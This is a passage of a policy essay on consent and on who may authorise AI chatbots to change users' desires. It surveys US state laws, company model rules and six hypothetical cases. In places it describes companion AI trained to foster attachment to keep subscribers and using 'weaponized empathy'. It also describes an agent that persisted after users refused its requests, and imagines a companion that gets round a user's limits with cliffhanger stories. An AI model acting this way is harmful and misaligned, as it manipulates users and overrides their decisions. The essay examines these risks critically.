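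All twelve require companies to tell users that they are talking to an AI. This protects people from one serious deception, but it would not have helped Lena, who already knew, and the people who mourned GPT-4o did not think it was human either. A more useful notice, like the warning Cohen recommended before a cingulotomy, would describe what the product may do to its users. For example, if a company's own research found that some people who use its chatbot every day become less interested in seeing friends, the notice could say so.

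All twelve laws also require a procedure for recognising users who express suicidal thoughts and directing them to help. Oregon asks companies to use clinical expertise in deciding what the chatbot does if the user continues. These rules could save lives, but they don't address the gradual change that may come before a crisis.

Ten of the laws go beyond disclosure when the user is a minor. They generally require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content, rewards for longer use and emotional manipulation, and to give parents some control. Connecticut is stricter and forbids a company to offer minors a chatbot if the company could reasonably foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

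Adults can mostly choose to use these same designs. One exception is in Washington, where companies must prevent chatbots from claiming to be human, even to adults who would want them to.

California added a different kind of safeguard in September 2026. Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that California developers will have to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them, and submit to an independent audit. This resembles the independent review of psychosurgery, except that the auditor examines a product rather than one patient. An auditor can find a design that makes many children dependent but will probably miss the child who reacts unusually.

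More laws may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states that year.

### New York's twelve forbidden features

New York's existing law had no special protections for minors. On 28 October 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York State Senate bill S9051B, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of a companion includes almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, so it also covers general-purpose chatbots.

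The law lists twelve features that companies may not provide to anyone under 18. They fall into four groups:

- **Pretending to be a person or a friend.** The chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or has feelings, or that it has a personal, professional or authority relationship with the user. It may not deceive minors about being a machine. The attorney general can add other features that simulate companionship.
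- **Emotional influence.** It may not offer personal opinions or emotional appeals, flatter the user, or raise the user's emotions beyond answering a prompt. It may not use health or personal information that the user gave more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session.
- **Harmful content.** It may not encourage or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse. It may not encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help, or produce sexually explicit material.
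- **Engagement at the expense of safety.** It may not pursue longer or more frequent use in ways that override its own safeguards.

Several of these resemble the behaviour of Kirk's warm chatbot. The law therefore addresses a likely cause of attachment and does not require proof that a particular child has suffered.

Adults may still use a companion that claims to have feelings or remembers their troubles, but the company must first check their age. It can take users at their word only if they say they are minors. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that works without government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company. It generally has to delete the information used for the check immediately afterwards. LaCasse notes in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* that companies have little time to prepare.

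Under New York's law, neither a minor nor a parent can consent to the forbidden features, and any contract waiving the company's liability is void. The 1977 commission was less strict and would have let parents consent to psychosurgery for a child, subject to outside approval. New York's rule is easy to defend when it stops a chatbot from saying it misses a child, because no child needs that, but harder to defend when it restricts memory. A chatbot that helps a 16-year-old with panic attacks would have to forget last week's attack, even if her psychiatrist had recommended the chatbot and her parents agreed. The law exempts customer service, narrowly limited research and technical tools, and internal business systems, but it has no medical exception like the one in Europe.

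### Chatbots that offer therapy

In the United States, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may then require the maker to show that the software is safe and effective before selling it. In November 2025 the FDA's advisers on digital health met to discuss mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not authorized any such devices by then.

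A company can usually avoid this process by marketing much the same conversations for friendship or general wellness. The 1977 commission's definition of psychosurgery had a similar weakness because it also depended on purpose. A companion chatbot might alter someone's mood more than a therapy chatbot does, yet face much less scrutiny because its maker makes no claims about depression.

States can regulate therapy itself through their power to license professionals. Illinois, Nevada and Utah were the first to pass laws on mental health chatbots, and Tobey and colleagues list five more that have followed. The Illinois law, in force since August 2025, allows only licensed professionals to provide therapy to the public. Therapists may use AI for paperwork. They may use it to support their work with recorded or transcribed sessions if the client knows its purpose and consents. They may not let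 it conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or make treatment decisions on its own.

Illinois's law defines consent better than most of the other rules do. The client's agreement must be specific, voluntary and in writing, and she can withdraw it. Accepting general terms of use does not count. That standard would have ruled out Facebook's reliance on its data policy in the experiment on users' moods. The client can consent only to a limited role for AI, so even a well-informed adult cannot authorize a company to offer her therapy from a chatbot alone.

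As a result, a company apparently could not offer Therabot to the public in Illinois, even with staff supervising it as they did in its successful trial, because the chatbot talks to patients directly. Oddly, the company could offer a warm companion that makes no claim to be therapy, although Kirk found no lasting emotional benefit from warmth. Licensing gives patients someone to hold responsible for bad treatment, but Illinois could keep that advantage by letting licensed therapists supervise adults' use of chatbots that have done well in trials.

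### The rules companies set for themselves

AI companies also publish rules for their own models, which can cover influence that the law permits. They revise the rules often, so the versions described here may have changed.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, tells the model not to exploit people's psychological weaknesses or bypass their reasoning. If Claude would not be comfortable telling a person how it is influencing them, that is a warning sign. Claude may let people rely on it if they would approve of this on reflection. It may also give emotional support while helping a person find support elsewhere.

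OpenAI's Model Spec forbids a model from steering users to pursue the model's own agenda, including through psychological manipulation. In October 2025 the company added a section on keeping users connected to other people, which discourages isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI gave this section its highest level of authority, so neither businesses that build on its models nor users can override it.

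Google DeepMind has concentrated on large-scale harm. In September 2025 it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for managing severe risks. Under this addition, the company looks for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. The addition could matter a great deal in an election, but it is not designed to protect someone who slowly loses interest in her friends.

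Anthropic's standard of approval on reflection respects the choice of an adult who has thought about it and wants a companion. But Lena's approval after four weeks would have the same weakness as Ruth's later endorsement. Anthropic could reduce this problem by having Claude ask regular users early what they would not want to lose. OpenAI's rule gives less weight to the user's approval, so it protects Lena better, but it denies some adults a relationship they might have chosen knowingly.

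These companies write their own rules, largely judge their own compliance and decide what to do when a model breaks the rules. The government's 1978 plan for psychosurgery also relied on surgeons to regulate themselves. An AI company can inspect millions of conversations, as Anthropic did in Sharma's study, but it also has a financial interest in users coming back.

The table compares who can permit an influence under each set of rules, who checks it and what can follow a breach:

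| Rules | Who authorizes the influence | Who checks it | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU bans on manipulation and exploitation | Nobody, if significant harm is likely; a patient or representative in lawful medical treatment | National authorities, on their own initiative or after a complaint | A fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Twelve state companion laws | Usually the adult user, by using the product after disclosure | Varies by state | Varies; in California, injured users can sue |
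| New York's S9051B | An adult, after an age check; nobody for a minor | The state attorney general | Up to $25,000 per violation, repayment of profits, damages, and destruction of data or algorithms |
| FDA rules on medical devices | The FDA for the product; the patient for her own treatment | The FDA, before and after sale | Warnings, seizure or a court order |
| Illinois therapy law | The client, for limited use by a therapist; nobody for therapy by AI alone | The state's professional regulator | Up to $10,000 per violation |
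| Companies' own rules | The company, which leaves some choices to business customers and users | Mainly the company | The company decides whether to correct or withdraw the model |

Only the FDA regularly weighs evidence of benefit before the public can use a product, and only when the maker presents the product as treatment. Most of the other authorities act after something has gone wrong. That may be too late when a product changes people's motivation, because a contented user has no reason to complain.

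### Whether age checks and feature bans do more harm than good

Alex Ambrose of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy institute, thinks legislators are repeating mistakes they made with social media. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that age checks inconvenience adults and make companies collect more personal information, while broad bans keep children from useful tools. Age checks could also deter some adults from using chatbots at all, such as a man who wants to talk about his grief at two in the morning.

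The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* that an earlier version of the New York bill covered school tutoring programs, reading aids, accessibility tools and research assistants, which it said do not pose the dangers of an AI companion. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several categories in the signed law are still broad or undefined. It is unclear, for example, when a tutor's ordinary encouragement becomes flattery.

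Supporters reply that the danger to children is too serious for lawmakers to wait. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that Alex Bores, who sponsored the bill in the state Assembly, said legislators had to act to prevent deaths like that of Adam Raine, a teenager whose family blames ChatGPT for his suicide. The Assembly passed the bill unanimously. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that helped draft it, called it the strongest such law in the country. The signed version addresses some of the objections by exempting narrow research and technical tools and limiting the storage of age data.

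The exemption may not help a tutor much, because it applies only if the system cannot respond on other subjects, and a pupil who is upset about an exam will sometimes bring up other things. The argument from suicide strongly supports forbidding a chatbot to encourage self-harm, secrecy or avoiding help, but it gives much less support to a ban on remembering that a pupil has dyslexia, if that counts as personal information.

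Ambrose proposes a "child flag" as an alternative to checking everyone's age. Parents would turn it on once in a device's settings, and apps would then have to recognise the user as a child. Adults would not need an age check, and the flag would reveal very little about the child. It would not protect children whose parents never turn it on, or who use somebody else's phone. New York's method protects more children, but every adult who wants the restricted features has to go through an age check.

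A ban is easiest to justify for features that no child needs, such as a chatbot's claim to love its user or its plea to keep their conversations secret. New York could ban those for every minor but allow memory and questions about feelings when a licensed professional supervises the chatbot and a parent agrees. A teenager old enough to understand the treatment should also have to agree, and be able to stop it without anyone's permission.

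## Who may authorize AI to change a person's motivations: six cases

New York's law treats minors and adults differently but takes little account of who wants the change or why. A smoker who asks a chatbot to help him stop craving cigarettes and a prisoner who can go home early only if he uses one are both adults, but the prisoner's consent should carry less weight. The psychosurgery rules did account for such differences, but they were written with a few hundred operations a year in mind, so what they imply for AI is an inference.

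### Three views of how much permission is needed

On the strictest view, a company that means to change what someone wants should need the kind of permission a Californian surgeon needs for psychosurgery: written consent, agreement from outside examiners that the person is able to decide, and a waiting period. Ruth would have lost as much if a chatbot had taken away her love of violins, and she would have been just as unlikely to complain afterwards. But these requirements would also hold back people who would benefit from the change. A smoker who decides on a Sunday night to quit would have to wait for a panel, and might have changed his mind by the time it met.

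Other people would give AI the same freedom to persuade that humans have. They argue that friends, preachers and novelists change what people want without asking permission, and that a general duty to get consent would make every conversation risky and give officials a say over which desires people may pick up from one another. Part of this argument comes from Kanwal and Tran, who point out that any design makes some actions easier than others.

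All conversation changes people, so change alone can't be what requires permission. Some ways of changing people can still require it, just as a surgeon needs signed consent even though train passengers brush against each other without asking. Douglas's test distinguishes a friend who says you drink too much, whose reasons you can dispute, from a system tuned to keep you coming back.

The third view is that safeguards should increase with the risk, as they did in the 1977 commission's scheme. An open argument would need no permission. A deliberate attempt to change a lasting desire would need specific consent, and an attempt by someone with power over the person would also need outside approval. Its weakness is that somebody has to judge the risk, often before there is much evidence, and companies will describe their products in whatever way attracts the fewest rules. It still seems the best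 of the three views, because it can protect the prisoner without interfering with the smoker.

### Where a chatbot differs from an operation

A surgeon can measure a lesion in cubic centimetres, while a chatbot's dose depends on how warm it is, what it talks about and how long the user stays. The user can reduce the dose whenever she likes, which is a reason for lighter rules. But if the chatbot learns from her replies, it also adjusts the dose itself, as patient X's implant did, and neither she nor the company knows in advance how much she will get.

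A chatbot destroys no tissue, and the user can delete it. Few trials have followed people long enough to show whether their old desires then return. Switching off a brain stimulator doesn't always restore a patient's earlier state. The same may be true of deleting a chatbot, though that is an inference from a very different treatment. Some losses would last even if the old desires returned. For example, friends whom Lena has turned down for two years may have stopped inviting her.

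Her freedom to close the app at any moment is also easy to overrate as a safeguard, because an app that strengthens her wish to stay makes her less likely to use that freedom.

The two also differ in purpose. A surgeon collects a fee for an operation, while a company selling subscriptions earns money for as long as the customer keeps wanting the product, even if she no longer likes it much.

The biggest practical difference between reviewing psychosurgery and reviewing AI is scale. American surgeons performed about 400 psychosurgical operations a year in the 1970s. Reviewing each for eight hours would have taken 3,200 hours a year, or about two full-time jobs. If a chatbot has 300 million users, reviewing each for one hour would take 150,000 people a year of full-time work, and the company would probably replace the version under review before they finished.

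Reviewers therefore have to examine the system's design. They can ask what the company trained it to achieve, when it sends messages, what it remembers, and what happened to people who used it. In August the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI, including how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

Monitoring is essential because trials can miss rare harms. Suppose a chatbot makes one user in 2,000 lose interest in her family. Among 300 million users, that is 150,000 people. Yet a trial of 2,000 people has a 37% chance of including no one harmed this way. A trial would need about 6,000 people to have a 95% chance of including at least one, and a single case would not show that the chatbot caused the harm.

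### A smoker who wants to stop wanting cigarettes

Omar, a hypothetical 50-year-old smoker, asks a chatbot to help him stop wanting cigarettes. Like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, he already wishes a different desire moved him. He also stands to benefit more than anyone else from the change.

In *A Fully Generative Motivational Interviewing Counsellor Chatbot* (2025), Ali, Mahmood and colleagues tested a chatbot on smokers who were less sure than Omar. The chatbot asks open questions and restates the answers, so that clients find their own reasons to change. This method suits Douglas's test well. The 106 smokers typically talked to the chatbot for 19 minutes. A week later, their confidence that they could quit had risen by an average of 1.7 points on a scale from 0 to 10. But there was no comparison group, and the researchers had mostly chosen people whose confidence was low, so some of the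 scores would probably have risen anyway.

Randomised trials give better evidence. *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot* cites a combined analysis of five trials with 58,796 people, in which those offered a chatbot or similar program were 1.29 times as likely to have stopped smoking at six months. If 10 in 100 people would have stopped without the program, about 13 would have stopped with it. These trials measured whether people smoked, so some of those who stopped may still have wanted to smoke.

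Omar's permission is enough because he has capacity, can close the app, and can start smoking again if he misses it. Nobody needs to review his individual case, although an outside body should check the chatbot's advice. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) cites a test in which only 14% of AI answers about quitting mentioned prescription medicines, so he might agree to use a chatbot without hearing about other help.

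A smoker who has not decided to quit should learn at the start that the chatbot is trying to move him toward quitting. Kanwal and Tran note that public health treats the desire to smoke as a legitimate target because addiction and misinformation help form it. That is a good reason to offer him the conversation, but he should be free to decline it.

### A companion app that increases attachment to keep subscribers

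Suppose a company finds that fewer subscribers cancel when its AI companion tells them it has been lonely, so the company trains it to say this more often. The company benefits. The subscribers may get some comfort, but Kirk's trial suggests it may not last.

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this kind of influence "preference laundering", because the system's aims end up looking like the user's own wishes. A system that knows her well can do this more easily. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot for a month and then showed them what AI had inferred about their values. Thirteen left convinced that AI can understand human values. The group was small, and their conviction doesn't prove them right. But people probably trust a companion more readily when it seems to understand them, and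 the researchers warn that such a system could use "weaponized empathy" to mislead its users.

The developer can't authorize an app to try to make a customer miss it when she is away on its own authority, because it collects the subscriptions. Her acceptance of the terms of service doesn't authorize this either. The developer could ask her plainly before she starts using the app. If most people would refuse, as seems likely, the developer can't assume that customers have already agreed.

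Some adults might agree to the feature. A housebound man may want something to look forward to, and he should be free to turn it on. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries and found that they often distinguish what AI should do by default from what it should do on request. That distinction works well here, provided an independent auditor also compares users who have the feature with similar users who don't. The man can cancel at any time, but nobody knows how long his attachment would last afterwards.

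### A mood chatbot on prescription

As of November 2026, the FDA had not authorized any chatbot for mental health care, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from the office that investigates for Congress. The closest product is Motivista, a prescription smartphone app that the FDA cleared in October. It treats the negative symptoms of schizophrenia, such as low motivation and loss of pleasure, so changing motivation is part of its purpose.

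In the trial, 457 patients used either Motivista or an app with lessons about schizophrenia for 16 weeks (Psychiatric News, *App May Help Reduce Negative Symptoms of Schizophrenia*, 2026). *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista* (Kuntz, 2026) reports that scores on a scale of motivation and pleasure improved by 6.8 points with Motivista and 4.2 with the other app. Patients who didn't get the treatment therefore improved about three fifths as much as those who did. The difference is modest but unlikely to be due to chance, and it came more from patients' social lives and hobbies than from work or study. All the patients were taking stable doses of medication, so the app may work differently for someone newly diagnosed.

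This case needs several permissions. The FDA can judge the product, and the psychiatrist can judge whether it suits the patient and watch for unwelcome changes, but the patient still has to agree to take it. Schizophrenia doesn't by itself remove her capacity to consent, though a patient with very little drive may find it easier to agree than to argue.

If she can't decide, a relative or guardian could agree for her, but her objection should stop the treatment. This is an inference from the 1977 proposals, under which her objection would have stopped surgery. A relative might reply that an app is much easier to undo than an operation, but for the same reason, she would lose little by stopping now and trying again when she is willing.

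### A parent who wants a teenager made more ambitious

Maya, an invented 15-year-old, draws constantly, gets average marks and is happy. Her father wants a chatbot to make her more ambitious without telling her. She might thank him at 30, but she would be judging his decision with the ambition he had chosen for her.

No one seems to have run a trial of such a program in healthy teenagers. Kanwal and Tran cite research showing that adolescents are particularly sensitive to rewards and to their peers, so a chatbot that offered prizes and approval might affect Maya more than it would an adult.

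Maya's father should be able to authorize a program that openly makes the case for working harder, if she knows its aim and can turn it off. Parents already shape their children's desires through piano lessons, praise and comparisons with relatives, and it would be strange to let him nag her but forbid him to pay for a program that encourages her. When he nags, she knows what he wants and can argue back, so he should not be able to authorize a program that is secret or that uses unpredictable rewards to get round her judgement.

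Maya isn't ill, so this isn't a typical case of surrogate consent, and she is old enough to have an opinion. Howard Dully's father also agreed to a change in his child that other people wanted, in that case a lobotomy. The comparison is loose because a chatbot is far milder, but it is a good reason to ask Maya whether she would want more ambition if her father didn't mind either way.

She could delete the chatbot later, but she could not get back the years she had spent on subjects she didn't care about. Nobody normally reviews what parents do at home, so the developer would have to build in the notice and the off switch. An auditor could check that they work.

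### An employer that installs a motivation coach

An insurance company puts an AI coach on every employee's computer to make them care more about their work. The company hopes to get more done. Some employees may enjoy their jobs more, while others may just work longer hours.

There is little evidence either way. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Health Promotion and Disease Reduction* lists a nonrandomized Japanese trial of an app for 24 employees, but the aim was to increase exercise and reduce depression and anxiety.

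The employees have the capacity to consent, but a manager who decides their pay may notice who has switched the coach off. John Doe felt pressure to please the hospital even though, by his own account, nobody had pressured him. There is less reason to infer such pressure for an employee, who can go home at night and look for another job, but she may still think it wiser to leave the coach on.

Kanwal and Tran give the example of someone who earns money to support a family and then works so much that the family suffers. An AI coach could cause this even if each of its messages sounded helpful. The employee could stop using it when she changed jobs, but that might be too late to save her marriage.

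An employer can reasonably require a program that teaches the work or reminds employees of deadlines, but should not be able to authorize an attempt to change how much the work matters to them. Each employee can authorize that for herself if refusing would not put her at a disadvantage. In practice, an outside provider would have to run the AI coach and keep the names of its users from the employer. Employees' representatives could review the design, but their approval should not commit anyone to using it.

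### Early release for using a program against aggression

A state offers prisoners earlier release if they complete an AI program meant to make them less aggressive. Prisoners would gain some freedom, the state would save money, and the public would be safer if the program worked. There seem to be no published results from such a program.

The offer may eventually make prisoners who refuse it worse off, which would undermine the best argument for it, that it only adds a choice. Suppose men with a particular sentence usually serve 48 months, and the state begins to release men after 44 months if they complete the program. The parole board may come to see the others as men who won't deal with their anger, and keep them for 60. A man who refuses would then serve 12 months more than he would have before the program existed.

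The Detroit judges and the 1977 commission both distrusted consent that depended on the hope of release. Applying their caution to conversations with a chatbot is an inference, and a conversation is much less dangerous than an operation on the amygdala. A prisoner can privately disagree with a chatbot. He also has a strong reason to tell it whatever he thinks will get him out, so the state might learn little about whether he had changed.

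If the state rewards people for using a program, it should not be the only body that approves it. A court or an independent board should see good results from volunteers who are not in custody before approving it. Each prisoner should have a lawyer and be able to earn the same sentence reduction by taking a course led by a person. The parole board should judge the prisoner's behavior and never see the program's transcripts. These safeguards could make the offer fair, but the prisoner would still have to agree to it himself and be free to stop.

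### What each authorizer can decide

| Authorizer | What it can decide | Whether its permission is enough |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether she wants the change | Yes, if she has capacity, understands the aim and can refuse without penalty |
| Parent, guardian or other surrogate | Whether someone who can't decide should have treatment | Only with a clinician's support and no objection from the patient |
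| Clinician | Whether a treatment suits the patient | No |
| Employer or other institution | Which programs people must use for their work | No |
| Developer | Whether to offer the product at all | No |
| Public body | Whether the design is safe enough and the offer is fair | No, but it can forbid a product or practice |

The user's permission can be enough for Omar but not for the prisoner, who would spend longer in custody for refusing. A public body has the most power to protect people who can't refuse freely, but in the United States the right to free speech limits what it can do.

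### The free speech objection

On 31 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for Chiles, a counsellor who had challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. Such therapy aims to change a client's sexual orientation or gender identity. Haynes Boone's *Supreme Court Holds Strict Scrutiny Applies to Colorado Conversion Therapy Law* (2026) explains that the ban, as applied to talk therapy, restricted speech based on its viewpoint. The ban must therefore pass strict scrutiny, which means that the state needs a compelling reason and must restrict no more speech than necessary. Chiles had emphasized that she used no medication or physical interventions, according to Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*. After this ruling, a state can probably regulate surgery intended to change a teenager's desires much more easily than talk therapy with the same aim.

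CAFE's *SCOTUS Ruling Dooms Conversion Therapy Ban* quotes Justice Jackson's warning in dissent that treatments consisting only of speech might become "effectively unregulatable". Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* objects that the Court had never before applied such a strict First Amendment test to a state's power to protect children from harmful therapy. Colorado's ban may still survive, because a lower court must now apply that test. Heath's attempt to change B-19's sexual orientation shows why critics worry about treating people for desires that others disapprove of.

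Chiles is a licensed human counsellor, so it is uncertain how far the ruling applies to chatbots. A law that let a chatbot praise ambition but not idleness would probably be hard to defend in court. A law against training a companion chatbot to reduce subscription cancellations would be easier to defend, because it applies whatever opinions the chatbot expresses.

Companies contest laws on design too. MediaPost's *NetChoice To Court* (2026) reports that NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, is challenging an Arkansas law against features that could cause addiction to social media. NetChoice has also sued New York over mandatory warning messages, which *NetChoice Sues New York* (Foster, 2026) describes as making websites speak for the state. A compulsory warning that an AI companion may weaken interest in friends could face the same objection. But in June a federal appeals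 court sided with Ohio over its law restricting minors' use of social media. Techdirt, a technology blog where Masnick and Gellis cover these cases, blamed the decision on moral panic.

Free speech is a strong objection to making Omar get official approval, because he asked for the conversation, but it is a weak defence of the prison program, in which the state would be using its power over a man to change his mind. The Detroit judges relied on the First Amendment to protect Doe from the state. Even if a company has a legal right to influence people without asking, doing so may still wrong them.

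### Why clicking "agree" is not enough

Much will therefore depend on the user's own consent, which companies usually collect with a button. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2015) observes in *Behavioural Sciences and the Regulation of Privacy on the Internet* that people tend to click OK on almost any request on their screens.

AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, have made permission requests more frequent. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), researchers questioned 16 users of agents and found that only three read these requests carefully, while 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners also gave up checking because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. If people don't read requests about what an agent can do on a computer, they probably won't read a weekly form about their attachment to a companion.

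A company can't ask users for consent only once. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that consent loses validity as developers change a system beyond what people agreed to. They write mainly about personal data, but the argument applies just as well to an AI's influence on its users. A user who accepted an AI companion in January may have a much more persuasive one by June.

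*Designing and Evaluating Granular Consent for Data Sharing in Cardiac Disease Prevention* (2026) found a similar dilemma among older heart patients, who wanted more control over sharing their medical data but fewer choices to make. The developer of an AI companion could provide both by asking for consent before the first conversation, and again only when a new version influences people differently or the user's habits have changed substantially.

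The wording of the question matters too. In *Options, Not Clicks*, people limited the scope of their permission in 46% of decisions when they used a new system designed for this, and in 13% when they used the ordinary method. Lena could similarly allow a chatbot to encourage her to exercise but not to comment on her friends. For some practices, though, better questions are not enough. Zuiderveen Borgesius argues that policymakers should consider banning a practice if society is better off without it. Training an AI companion to deepen attachment in people who never asked for that seems a good candidate for a ban.

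### Instructions written in advance

Before her first conversation, Lena could write: "If I turn down my friends three weeks in a row, tell me, and be less affectionate until I have seen them." People already use software to hold themselves to such decisions, for instance by locking themselves out of Facebook after 30 minutes a day. *SwitchTube* (2026) notes that people easily get round lenient tools, while strict ones work better but often frustrate people into abandoning them.

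*Not Now, Ask Later* (2021) found that users weaken such settings over time but expect to strengthen them again soon. According to *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), people who expect temptation may pay to restrict their own future choices, but people who don't expect it are unlikely to. Advance instructions may therefore be least useful to the people who need them most, so a company should not treat an empty settings page as permission.

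Like a patient with capacity, Lena should be able to overrule her earlier instructions. She could make them stricter at once, but relax them only after waiting three days and rereading her original reasons. The three-day wait is a guess at what would suit a chatbot habit, borrowed from California's 72-hour wait for psychosurgery.

The companion might also follow Lena's instructions too literally. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several of an agent's requests, but the agent carried on using another approach. A companion that could no longer say it missed Lena might keep her talking with a story that always stopped at an exciting point. She should therefore ask a friend, or a program from a different company, to track how often she goes out.

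Her instructions could become a nuisance if she changed for good reasons. She might, for example, see less of her old friends because she had joined a choir and made new ones. If the instructions expired after a year unless she renewed them, she would not stay bound by preferences she no longer held.
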